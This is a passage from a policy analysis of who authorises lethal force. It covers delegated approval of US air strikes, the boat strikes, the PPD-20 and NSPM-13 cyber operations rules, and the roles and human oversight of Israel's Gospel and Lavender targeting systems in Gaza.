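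The timing cannot settle the question, because too much changed at once. Within about two months Townsend issued his directive, Trump took office and the fighting moved into the crowded western half of Mosul. An invented example shows how misleading the totals can be. Suppose that a strike on open ground kills 0.05 civilians on average and a strike in dense streets kills 0.5, and that neither figure ever changes:

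| | Strikes on open ground | Strikes in dense streets | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 200 | 140 |
| After | 400 | 1,600 | 820 |

Deaths rise almost sixfold although no strike has become more careless. The military could fairly cite such figures as a partial defence, but delegation may be one reason for the extra strikes. Warren had said that its purpose was "a more rapid execution of strikes". If half the later strikes in dense streets happened only because approval was quick, delegation accounts for 400 of the deaths, and a comparison of deaths per strike would not show them.

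Townsend argued for the opposite effect. He said that when the front stalled, the two sides threw explosives at each other across a street for days, and civilian deaths went up. If so, quick strikes that kept the Iraqi army moving could have saved lives, which a tally of people killed by coalition bombs would not show. The Iraqis did advance faster after the directive, but they were also attacking a different part of the city.

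The higher headquarters may not have been much of a check. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, Votel's predecessor, at night to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. Gersten is not a neutral witness, since he thinks commanders should make these decisions. He may also have called only when his case was strong. Having to wake a four-star general could have discouraged weaker requests even if Austin never refused one.

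To separate these causes, researchers would need a record of every strike and every request that officers refused or dropped. The record would have to include the approver's rank, the time from request to decision, the casualty estimate, how long anyone had watched the target, how built-up the area was, and a death toll from investigators on the ground. Researchers could then compare strikes in the same district and week that officers of different ranks had approved. They could also compare targets whose casualty estimates were just under the cut-off for higher approval with those just over it, which should be similar except for who decided. A cluster of estimates just under the cut-off would suggest that staffs were adjusting their figures to avoid asking for higher approval.

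Much of this information may not exist. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises a Dutch civilian protection group, told Defense Daily that the military never checks predicted deaths against actual ones. The Pentagon replied that it was generally impractical to measure how well any one estimation tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said such measurement was both practical and necessary.

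Records are worst for the strikes approved at the lowest levels of command. Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, explain that a unit can skip the usual targeting process by invoking self-defence or the defence of a partner force. An air force officer told the New York Times that such strikes made up about 80 per cent of the total by late 2018. The research organisation RAND found that the team tracking civilian casualties received much less video from these strikes than from planned ones.

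A ground commander approved a strike at Baghuz, Syria, this way in March 2019. The Times reported that the strike had killed dozens of civilians. The U.S. Army review found that the commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area. Waldman and Paradis propose an automatic audit of every strike that bypasses the normal process. This would still let commanders act at once but make self-defence less attractive as a way around the rules.

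On present evidence, delegation probably increased civilian deaths by increasing the number of strikes, but nobody has shown that it made the average strike more dangerous to civilians.

### Four presidential policies

In Mosul, the pace of the battle gave commanders a real argument for approving strikes locally. The argument is weaker for a planned strike on a suspected militant in Somalia or Yemen, because there is usually time to ask the president. Waldman and Paradis note that, according to the American targeting manual, a deliberate strike normally takes at least 24 hours to prepare, and as many as ten days.

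Presidents have nonetheless given very different answers about who should decide. In 2011 and 2012, planned drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia needed the agreement of seven decision-makers, including the president, and one objection was enough to stop a strike, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Four policies followed:

| Policy | President | Who approved planned strikes |
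|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Obama | Senior officials from several agencies reviewed each proposed target; the president decided if they disagreed |
| 2017 | Trump | The president approved a plan for each country; commanders chose targets within it |
| October 2022 | Biden | The president approved each person added to the target list |
| February 2025 | Trump | Senior commanders, if the government had designated the target's group as terrorist |

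Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed the 2025 directive at a meeting with the leaders of Africa Command in Germany. A defence official told Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, that it was partly a response to commanders' complaints that White House involvement had made them too slow to strike fleeting targets. The directive also widened the range of people whom commanders could target, which faster approval alone would not have required. Under Joe Biden, strikes had typically aimed at the leaders of terrorist groups. One senior official acknowledged to CBS News that the new approach could weaken terrorist groups sooner but carried a greater risk of mistakes and civilian deaths.

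The White House had never controlled every strike. U.S. Africa Command distinguishes deliberate strikes, which go through several levels of review, from defensive ones, which protect American or partner forces in imminent danger. Commanders could approve defensive strikes themselves under Biden too, so the effect of a policy that looked strict depended partly on how broadly they defined danger to a partner.

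American forces carried out about ten strikes in Somalia in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. The directive probably contributed to the increase, but Trump also wanted a larger campaign. On 1 February 2025, before Hegseth signed the directive, Trump announced that he had personally ordered a strike on Islamic State fighters in the mountains of northern Somalia. He could have approved many more strikes one at a time even without the directive. Comparing the number of requests the White House refused before the directive with the number commanders refused afterwards would help separate the two explanations, but neither figure is public.

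Delegation here was a political choice in a way that it could not be for a boost-phase interceptor, because each president had enough time to decide on planned strikes himself. Trump loosened the rules in 2017, Biden required White House permission again when he took office in January 2021, and Trump loosened them again in 2025. No new missile or radar explains these changes, and each president could have taken the authority back with a signature.

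This makes civilian control easier to defend in principle, since voters can replace a president who delegates too much. But voters have to know about the delegation first, and presidents kept much of their strike policy classified. The public learned of the February 2025 directive because officials described it anonymously to CBS News, and Hegseth confirmed it publicly in a post that said only "Correct."

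### Who ordered the boat strikes

People who want elected leaders to keep control of decisions about force often assume that those leaders will be more cautious than their officers. The American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, which began in the Caribbean on 2 September 2025 and spread to the eastern Pacific, are a useful test of this assumption because the government announces who ordered each attack.

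Isacson and Walsh, in *Killing Spree*, a report for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that regards the strikes as murder, counted the announcements up to 14 July 2026:

| Official named as directing the strike | Strikes | People killed | Killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Donald Trump | 19 | 76 | 4.0 |
| Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth | 14 | 50 | 3.6 |
| General Francis Donovan, head of Southern Command | 30 | 95 | 3.2 |

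The two civilians directed just over half of the 63 strikes, and those strikes caused 57 per cent of the deaths. The last column is weak evidence of anyone's caution, because it depends mostly on how many people were on each boat. Strikes that Trump, Hegseth or Donovan refused would be better evidence, but Southern Command told the Pentagon's inspector general that it could not publicly describe how it chooses between attacking a boat and stopping it.

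Officials could choose whether to fire, because speed did not force them to. The Coast Guard has long pursued such boats, fired warning shots and disabled their engines. Two retired officers whom Isacson and Walsh quote say it has stopped more than 1,000 boats this way without deliberately killing anyone, and these operations continue alongside the strikes. Civilians chose the more violent method and defended it in public. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued the day after the first attack that traffickers budgeted for lost cargo, and that "what will stop them is when you blow them up".

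The first attack also involved a delegated decision. It left two survivors on the wreckage, and Admiral Frank Bradley, a special operations commander, ordered a second strike that killed them. Hegseth told a cabinet meeting that he had authorised the initial attack and watched it live, then "moved on to my next meeting" (Michigan Public, 2025). He said that he had not seen any survivors and that Bradley had "complete authority" to order the second strike.

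According to *From Denial to Defiance* (2025), Bradley was acting under powers that Hegseth had delegated for the whole campaign. Hegseth could have kept the decision on any further strike for himself, or stayed to watch. Four days after the cabinet meeting, he said he "would have made the same call". If he meant it, requiring his approval would have made his responsibility clearer but would not have saved the two men.

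Feaver's model of civilians as principals and officers as agents helps explain this. Close civilian supervision restrains an officer only when the civilian wants less force than the officer does, and it leads to more force when the civilian wants more. Approval by a senior civilian may still be worthwhile for accountability, but it cannot replace limits on whom the armed forces may attack and on what evidence.

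The administration says the strikes are lawful and that it is in an armed conflict with groups it has designated as terrorist. Its main legal argument is in a still-secret Justice Department memo dated three days after the first attack. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2025, Hegseth said that Trump could take military action "as he sees fit" to defend the country, according to Fortune (2025).

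Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reported that the campaign had killed at least 246 people in 73 disclosed attacks by 30 November 2026. A task force under Southern Command killed six people in that day's strike. The command said "confirmed intelligence" had linked the boat to trafficking, but did not publish the intelligence or identify the dead. Americans can therefore usually learn who ordered a strike but cannot judge whether the order was justified.

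## Military cyber operations and the 2018 presidential delegation

In August 2018 President Trump moved approval of many military cyber operations from the White House to the Pentagon. These operations disrupt, damage or take control of computers and the equipment they run. U.S. Cyber Command, whose commander answers to the defence secretary, carries them out.

### Why officers want permission in advance

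Feaver and Geers find that their three causes of pre-delegation (speed, surprise and scarce skill) also apply in cyberspace. An attacker may prepare for months or years, but the code then crosses a network at close to the speed of light and has often done its damage before even a local commander can collect evidence. Feaver and Geers therefore expect software to handle some defence automatically.

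Cyber attacks are difficult to predict, which makes it hard to write exact conditions for responding to them. Antivirus companies routinely collect more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, and the most advanced attacks exploit flaws that only the attacker knows about. Few political leaders understand the technology well enough to choose between responses in a crisis. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, pointed out that a president can decide to bomb a factory at any time, but a sophisticated cyber attack needs months or years of work inside the target's systems.

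Time pressure affects offensive operations differently, because the attacker can lose access to the target. A team may get in through a software flaw and lose its way in when the owner repairs it. Suppose, as an invented example, that access lasts 60 days on average, with the same chance of losing it each day. The chance of still having it after a review lasting t days is

e^(−t/60).

The team would lose 39 per cent of its opportunities during a 30-day review and only 5 per cent during a three-day review. But if breaking in takes four months, officials can do most of the review during that time and lose very little. Some questions would have to wait, since planners may not know what they can damage until they are inside. The risk of losing access is therefore a better reason to start reviews early than to abolish them.

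### What the 2012 directive required

Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. The directive, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation, including spying, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, and serious harm to American foreign policy or the economy.

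The head of the department proposing the operation judged whether it met that threshold. As with the casualty estimate for an air strike, the proposer's own forecast therefore determined who had to approve the attack. Many operations seem to have met the threshold, since i360Gov's *Trump's Looser Reins on Offensive Cyber Get Positive Reviews from Army* described White House approval as necessary in most cases.

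Departments also had to coordinate their plans with others, including the State and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies. A working group took up policy questions that the departments could not settle, and disputes could then go to the deputy heads of departments and finally to the cabinet-level principals. Officials had to consider possible retaliation, the intelligence they might gain or lose, and the precedent the operation would set for other countries. They also needed the consent of any country where they expected effects, unless an exception such as self-defence applied. Much of the delay could therefore come from disagreement between departments before the president had seen a plan.

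PPD-20 pre-delegated narrow authority for emergencies. The defence secretary could act against an imminent or ongoing attack if there was no time to get the president's approval, but had to report to the president as soon as feasible. The action had to be nonlethal, no larger than the threat required and unlikely to have significant consequences. This was much more cautious than Eisenhower's advance authorisation to use nuclear weapons, because it left the gravest operations with the president even in an emergency. The emergency authority mattered most for defensive action with effects inside the United States, which otherwise needed the president's approval, however mild.

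The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the directive under freedom of information law, but the National Security Agency (NSA) refused to release it. According to EPIC (2013), the text became public when Glenn Greenwald published it in the Guardian.

### What changed in 2018

Trump rescinded PPD-20 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). According to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*, critics of the old process thought it delayed operations unnecessarily. Its defenders valued it as a way to consider all the possible repercussions of an attack. A White House cybersecurity official said in 2019 that the new process was much quicker and gave "more authority to the people who need to actually make those decisions" (WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has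 yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*).

NSPM-13 is classified, so what is publicly known about it comes from officials and lawyers. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's general counsel said it allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes the memorandum as letting the Pentagon and Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval.

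Congress passed a defence policy law the same year that classed cyber operations as a "traditional military activity", according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to 'revaluate' offensive cyber guardrails*. The label matters because American law requires the president to approve covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees, but exempts traditional military activities. Together, the law and the memorandum removed two reasons for bringing a secret cyber operation to the president.

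Joe Biden's administration reviewed the memorandum and in 2022 moved to give the State Department a part in decisions. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who had co-chaired a national commission on cyber policy, objected that other departments would be intervening "in the midst of the execution phase" (SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized*). That is a fair objection to consulting diplomats once an operation is under way, but not to consulting them while a team is still gaining access to a network. The government has not published the revised terms. The delegation evidently survived in some form, because Katherine Sutton, Trump's nominee to oversee cyber policy at the Pentagon, promised senators in 2025 that she would reassess it.

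| | PPD-20 (2012) | NSPM-13 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the authority? | Obama | Trump |
| Who could approve an operation? | The president, if significant consequences or effects inside the United States were likely; otherwise, in most cases, departments, after coordination | The defence secretary and Cyber Command, for many operations |
| Under what conditions? | Written criteria, public since the leak | Classified |
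| Until when? | No end date; Trump rescinded it after six years | No public end date |
| Who could find out and revoke it? | The president, who received annual reports | The president; Congress saw the text after 17 months |

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Feaver and Geers think the comparison with nuclear weapons supports some delegation but also gives reasons for caution. Cyber weapons do less damage, so a mistaken order is usually less harmful and commanders can have looser rules. Cyber attacks also happen constantly, whereas the emergencies that Eisenhower planned for never came.

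But the lower stakes also weaken the need for delegation. Eisenhower gave up some control because the alternative might have been no reply to a nuclear attack. After a cyber attack, the president is normally alive and can still be reached for a decision a day later, and the damage is often temporary or reversible. Many cyber attacks also unfold in stages over a longer period, which gives defenders several chances to stop them.

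Cyber attackers are also much harder to identify. The origin of a ballistic missile is clear, but investigators often trace a cyber attack to a hacked, abandoned computer and can go no further. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on the networks of Central Command. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence service but could not establish which one. Because a removable flash drive had carried the code in, they banned such drives throughout the armed forces, which protected the networks without requiring them to identify the attacker.

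Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation strongest in defence, where technicians can discard hostile traffic or isolate infected machines without knowing who sent the attack. In a serious attack from abroad, a commander might stop the malicious program on the attacking computer while leaving its other programs running. If that failed, the commander might shut down the whole computer, which could also be running part of another country's hospital system. Feaver and Geers would allow damage outside American networks only when nothing else could stop a grievous attack, and would require confirmation of who was responsible before any significant retaliation.

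They thought any delegation would probably be for defence, but warned that nuclear pre-delegation had spread beyond defence and that cyber pre-delegation was even more likely to. NSPM-13, issued a year after they published, covered offensive operations.

NSPM-13 also appears to have dropped the condition that had justified pre-delegation. Eisenhower's commanders could retaliate only if they could not reach the president, and PPD-20's emergency power applied only if there was no time to ask. The public descriptions of NSPM-13 mention time-sensitive operations but no duty to try to reach the president first. If they are accurate, the memorandum is closer to Trump's 2025 directive on air strikes, which let commanders decide even when the White House could have.

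### What is known about the effects

Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 per cent more than in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That is about 22 a day. General Joshua Rudd, who heads the command, expected the number to rise in 2026.

PPD-20 never required the president to examine every mission, which would be impossible at 22 a day. It sent the president mainly operations likely to have significant consequences or effects inside the United States, and it did not apply to ordinary defence of the government's own networks. Rudd did not say how many of the missions were offensive and how many defensive. The increase also came seven years after NSPM-13, so other causes may explain it. A fair test would compare the number of offensive operations before and after August 2018, and how long each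 took to be approved, but the government has published neither set of figures.

In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) praised his staff for combining cyber effects and intelligence with Operation Absolute Resolve, the American military mission in Venezuela. This operation is poor evidence about delegation because the older rules, PPD-20, might have allowed the same thing. They did not restrict cyber attacks that were part of a military action the president had already approved. The command also sent teams on more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions in 2025 to search partner countries' networks for intruders. These missions are a less demanding test of who may authorise an attack because the host government takes part in them.

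Some observers feared in 2018 that easier approval of cyber operations would lead to escalation. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, thought those fears might be overblown. No publicly known crisis since then has begun with an operation approved under NSPM-13, which supports their view. The evidence is weak, however, because a failed cyber operation, unlike a bombed house, may stay secret. Feaver and Geers note that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, was meant to stay secret and that a simple error in its code may have exposed it.

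Congress has struggled to review both the rules and the operations. Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said it took more than 17 months to get the documents Congress needed for oversight. After reading NSPM-13 he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place", which suggests that the memorandum contained real limits. Potomac Officers Club's *White House Releases Document Governing US Cyber Ops Policy* reported that members of the Senate committee could review it too. The delay means that the Pentagon was using the power for more than a year before its overseers could check those limits.

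Even after lawmakers had seen the rules, they had trouble finding out what officers did under them. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of sensitive military cyber operations and to brief them every quarter. In *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*, the Senate committee complained in 2025 that the notifications "continue to be vague" and did not give it enough information for adequate oversight. It added that the Pentagon was often several years late with other legally required cyber reports. Sutton promised to provide enough information.

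Congress had created Sutton's post to strengthen civilian control of Cyber Command. She had been the command's chief technology adviser, so she knew its work unusually well. She also told senators that she wanted to speed up its operations. In Feaver's terms, she was a well-informed principal whose preferences were close to her agent's. That makes the command less likely to disobey her, but also makes her less likely to question an operation that it is eager to run.

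Much now depends on Rudd because he also directs the NSA. A cyber attack can reveal that the United States was inside a network and so end its spying there. Under PPD-20, officials from several departments had to weigh that loss. In January 2026, Rudd defended having "a single leader making an informed risk decision on behalf of the nation" in his written answers to senators, *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*. This arrangement is quicker, but diplomats and law enforcement officials may have no say in the decision.

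### Local commanders, private companies and AI

The government loosened its approach further in 2026. Rudd told the Senate that the new national cyber strategy gave "additional operational latitude". He wants field commanders to be able to use cyber weapons at the "lowest possible level", with Cyber Command setting standards and checking that operations do not interfere with one another. He would leave it to civilian leaders to decide whether a cyber attack on the United States amounts to an act of war and whether to respond in self-defence.

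On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum allowing vetted private American companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online under federal direction and control (Mayer Brown, *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026). The legal analysis *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* explains that the government must give express written approval before a company causes any cyber effects. Officials therefore keep the formal power to decide, while companies carry out the operations. Seven months earlier Rudd had told senators that, under Pentagon policy, only federal military personnel may conduct military operations that use destructive cyber capabilities. The two rules can coexist because the new programme is not military, but they put similar tools under different controls.

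The programme also depends on identifying attackers correctly. *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it excludes hackers directed by a foreign state. Yet Rudd says that Russia encourages, or at least tolerates, criminal groups that indirectly serve its purposes. If officials misjudge who directs such a group, an American company could attack people who work for the Russian state.

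Artificial intelligence could make early review harder. Rudd thinks it could help the command exploit vulnerabilities and increase the speed and scale of operations, and he says many of the command's pilot projects already have operational effects. If software cuts a four-month break-in to four days, officials can no longer complete a 30-day review before the command gets in. They would have to approve types of operation in advance, accept losing some opportunities, or review much faster.

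Official statements do not explain who may authorise an operation run by an AI system. Rudd promised to favour AI that "augments human decision-making". The Senate committee sent him six written questions about AI, on subjects such as funding, data and foreign competitors. None of them was about whether software may begin an operation or extend it to a new target, or whose approval that would need.

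Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, prioritised fast adoption over the cautious governance Biden had favoured, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon afterwards. The 2023 version of that policy, including its requirements for human judgment over the use of force, did not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities.

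## Israel's strike approvals in Gaza after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began bombing Gaza the same day, and changed which officers could approve a strike and how many civilians they could put at risk. The IDF also had software that suggested targets much faster than analysts could find them, but the software could not authorise a strike. Public debate has nevertheless focused on the software.

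### The orders of 7 and 8 October

The New York Times reconstructed the first order in December 2024. The order let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on many kinds of military target even if as many as 20 civilians might die, according to *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters summary in The Nightly. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could generally approve a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, though they could sometimes risk up to five and, rarely, ten, The Jerusalem Post reported. The order also let officers attack militants at home with their families, whereas previously they had waited until a target was alone outdoors.

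The older limits had not kept civilian deaths low. Merriam and Schmitt's *Israeli Targeting* (2015) cites a UN estimate that more than 2,000 Palestinians died in the 2014 war, over half of them civilians.

A second order, late on 8 October, let strikes put a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day at risk. The IDF removed that limit two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes they considered lawful, according to Ynet. The daily limit had been a constraint. By the air force's count, it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or about 860 a day, so the limit allowed an average of fewer than 0.6 civilians at risk per target. Military sources said the limit was meant to hold down the number of strikes.

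Senior commanders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians (Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024)). The IDF began tightening the rules in November 2023, when it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger to hit a low-level militant, according to Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The new limit would be ten, the most allowed before the war, and then only rarely.

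The IDF told the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement and that its methods were lawful (The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*). A senior officer said the military's leaders had believed Israel's existence was at stake.

People disagree about what the limit meant. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a reply to the New York Times by writers whom the IDF had briefed, argues that a limit determines which rank must decide and is not a quota of permitted deaths. An officer whose strike falls under the limit must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive, and may refuse. The reply adds that armies normally delegate authority in a campaign of this size, which involved up to five divisions.

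This fairly describes how such limits are supposed to work, and the American cut-off values worked the same way on paper. The system depends on officers actually making the second judgment. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, doubts that lawyers could have examined every strike rigorously. It suggests that legal advice may have been reduced to saying whether the predicted deaths were within the accepted number.

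### How Gospel and Lavender produced a target

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects to attack, while Lavender deals with people. Yuval Abraham, a journalist at the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described Gospel's role in November 2023 and Lavender's the following April. The Washington Post then interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, for an investigation that the NZ Herald republished. Together with research by Human Rights Watch, these accounts give the following sequence:

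1. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, gathered intercepted messages, phone data, drone footage and satellite images in a store known as "the pool".
2. Gospel searched this data for signs of military use. It might, for example, pick out a small change in a field where Hamas had buried a rocket launcher. A former officer said that this cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Lavender gave each person a score for how likely they were to belong to an armed group.
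3. An analyst vetted the suggestion, and a senior officer added it to the target bank, a list of people and places to strike.
4. For a person, a tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when the target's phone reached a particular place, often the family home.
5. Other software estimated how many civilians were there.
6. A commander decided whether to strike.

Lavender's scores probably came from positive unlabelled learning, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024). Engineers give the software data on known or suspected militants, and it looks for people in the general population who resemble them. Someone's score could rise if they were in a chat group with a suspect, or if they often changed phones or addresses, as people displaced by war also do.

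Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. Suppose, for illustration, that 40,000 of a million adults are fighters. A strict cut-off that flags 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else produces 24,960 names, of whom about 4 per cent are not fighters. A looser cut-off that flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of everyone else produces 55,200 names, of whom about 35 per cent are not fighters. An intelligence officer who loosens the cut-off can therefore expose thousands more civilians to attack without changing the rules of engagement.

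Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked 37,000 men, and that about one in ten (about 3,700) had only a loose connection to an armed group or none. According to Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, they also said that Unit 8200 widened the search in the first weeks of the war.

The civilian estimates could also be crude. A soldier described checking about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and dividing by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the screen showed green and the file could go to a commander. For a building that normally housed 60 people, a result of 25 per cent would lead the commander to expect 15 there, which is under the limit of 20. If half the people still in the district were small children without phones or had phones with flat batteries, the true number would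 be 30. Flat batteries were likely because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza. As in Mosul, an estimate that missed people could let someone of too low a rank make the decision.

### What a person checked, and for how long

Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target, and both a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Two people told the Washington Post that when the war began, the IDF cut the requirement for Lavender's suggestions from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. Another said that soldiers at first halved the intelligence work, which he thought acceptable in wartime, but that "then they sometimes cut all the work". At certain times they checked only that the target was male.

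Abraham's source spent about 20 seconds on each name, while the Washington Post's sources gave a range from three minutes to five hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 of them were vetting at any moment, they would finish the list of 37,000 names in about two hours at 20 seconds a name, 18 hours at three minutes, or 77 days at five hours.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Washington Post's findings of longer checks to argue that reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. But the Post also found that some soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all, so its findings do not establish that every target was properly checked.

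The IDF's account is very different:

| | Officers and soldiers who spoke to journalists | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people on how likely they are to be militants | Cross-references existing intelligence; does not predict who is a terrorist |
| Check on a suggested target | From 20 seconds to five hours, and sometimes none | An analyst examines it independently and an authorised intelligence officer approves it |
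| Civilian harm | Commanders accepted 15 or 20 deaths for any junior militant | Commanders assess each strike individually, never by category |
| Effect of the tools | Let soldiers cut corners | Fewer errors and less harm to civilians |

The dispute over what Lavender does is the easiest to test. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in February 2023 the head of data science at Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which rated people in Gaza by their suspected links to militants. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The denial is hard to reconcile with the presentation unless the IDF had stopped using the tool.

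On the other points, both accounts could be true. The IDF's official explanation (2024, updated October 2026) mostly describes what its procedures require, while the soldiers described what people did in the first weeks. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, reconciles the accounts this way and notes that the IDF has not explicitly denied the 20-second check. He also suspects that lawyers could not have kept up with the strikes. He estimates that about ten were reviewing targets at any time, while the air force was hitting 36 an hour.

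That leaves each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but not absurd, and analysts had vetted some of those targets before the war. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that armies don't require a lawyer to review every file, especially in large-scale fighting. But he had reviewed thousands himself, and said his concerns had several times averted a mistake that would undoubtedly have killed civilians.

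### Three causes of the rise in strikes

The rise in strikes had three main causes: more suggested targets, approval at lower ranks and a higher permitted civilian toll. Each one limits the number of strikes separately. If staff discard targets above the civilian limit before anyone reviews them, then

strikes per day = the smaller of (targets within the limit) and (files that approvers can decide).

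In the invented figures below, 30 per cent of targets fall within the old civilian limit and 90 per cent within the new one.

| What changes | Targets suggested per day | Within the limit | Files approvers can decide | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Software only | 200 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Software and lower ranks | 200 | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| Software and higher limit | 200 | 180 | 10 | 10 |
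| Lower ranks and higher limit | 10 | 9 | 150 | 9 |
| All three | 200 | 180 | 150 | 150 |

With software alone, strikes rise from three a day to ten but no further, because senior officers have no time to read more files. Another 50 permissible targets join the queue every day. A higher limit just lengthens the queue until lower ranks are allowed to approve targets, which clears the queue and lets the higher limit add strikes.

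The order of 7 October changed both how much civilian harm was acceptable and who could accept it, because it set a limit for officers of a given rank. The IDF could have changed one without the other. If it had let generals accept 20 civilian deaths but kept mid-ranking officers at zero, strikes on militants at home with their families would have needed a general's approval.

The software was not the main cause of the first surge. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The air force hit more than eight times that many a day in the first 100 hours. It could do so because it had a bank of targets from before the war, and because more officers could now approve strikes that endangered more people. (Some targets in the bank may have come from Gospel, which the IDF had used since 2021.)

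The Gospel software became more important when the IDF's bank of targets ran low. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that Gospel refilled the bank fast enough for the bombing to continue without a break. On 2 November 2023 the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets, but that figure does not show how many of them originated with the software.

People also enlarged the supply of targets by deciding that junior militants were worth bombing in their homes. According to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch, Gospel's categories included "power targets", civilian buildings that the IDF attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Better software would have found more of these buildings, but only after someone had decided that they counted as targets.

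The death toll reflects all of these decisions. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Many could have been within the new limit for mid-ranking officers, but the number killed does not show who approved a strike or whether software had suggested it.

### Did the software merely follow orders?

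David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against giving large data sets "almost supernatural powers". People set the rules of engagement, he said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), so if things were going wrong, the rules were at fault, not the machines. Kahn and colleagues similarly think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

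The timing of the surge and the table both support Omand. Commanders chose the limits, the ranks and the cut-off, and could have kept the old ones while using the same software.

Large numbers of machine-generated suggestions may change how people apply the rules. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes time pressure imposed by the enemy, as with an incoming missile, from time pressure that superiors create by expecting people to keep pace with a machine. It quotes an Israeli source who said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". By that measure, an analyst who spends an hour on a doubtful name looks slow. Analysts also have a reason to approve suggestions to avoid blame. If an analyst rejects a suggestion and the man turns out to be a commander, the mistake is the analyst's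 own, but after a wrongful approval the analyst can blame the software. Automation bias could add to this, though experiments on it give mixed results.

Senior commanders had less chance than analysts to correct for any of this. Analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. A commander who knew that Lavender was wrong about one name in ten could not be more careful with its suggestions unless he knew which suggestions were Lavender's.

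In a book written before he took command of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel argued that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" that delayed the production of targets. Removing that delay is reasonable when a target is about to fire a rocket. A strike on a junior militant asleep at home is less urgent, and human review gave someone a chance to notice a mistake.

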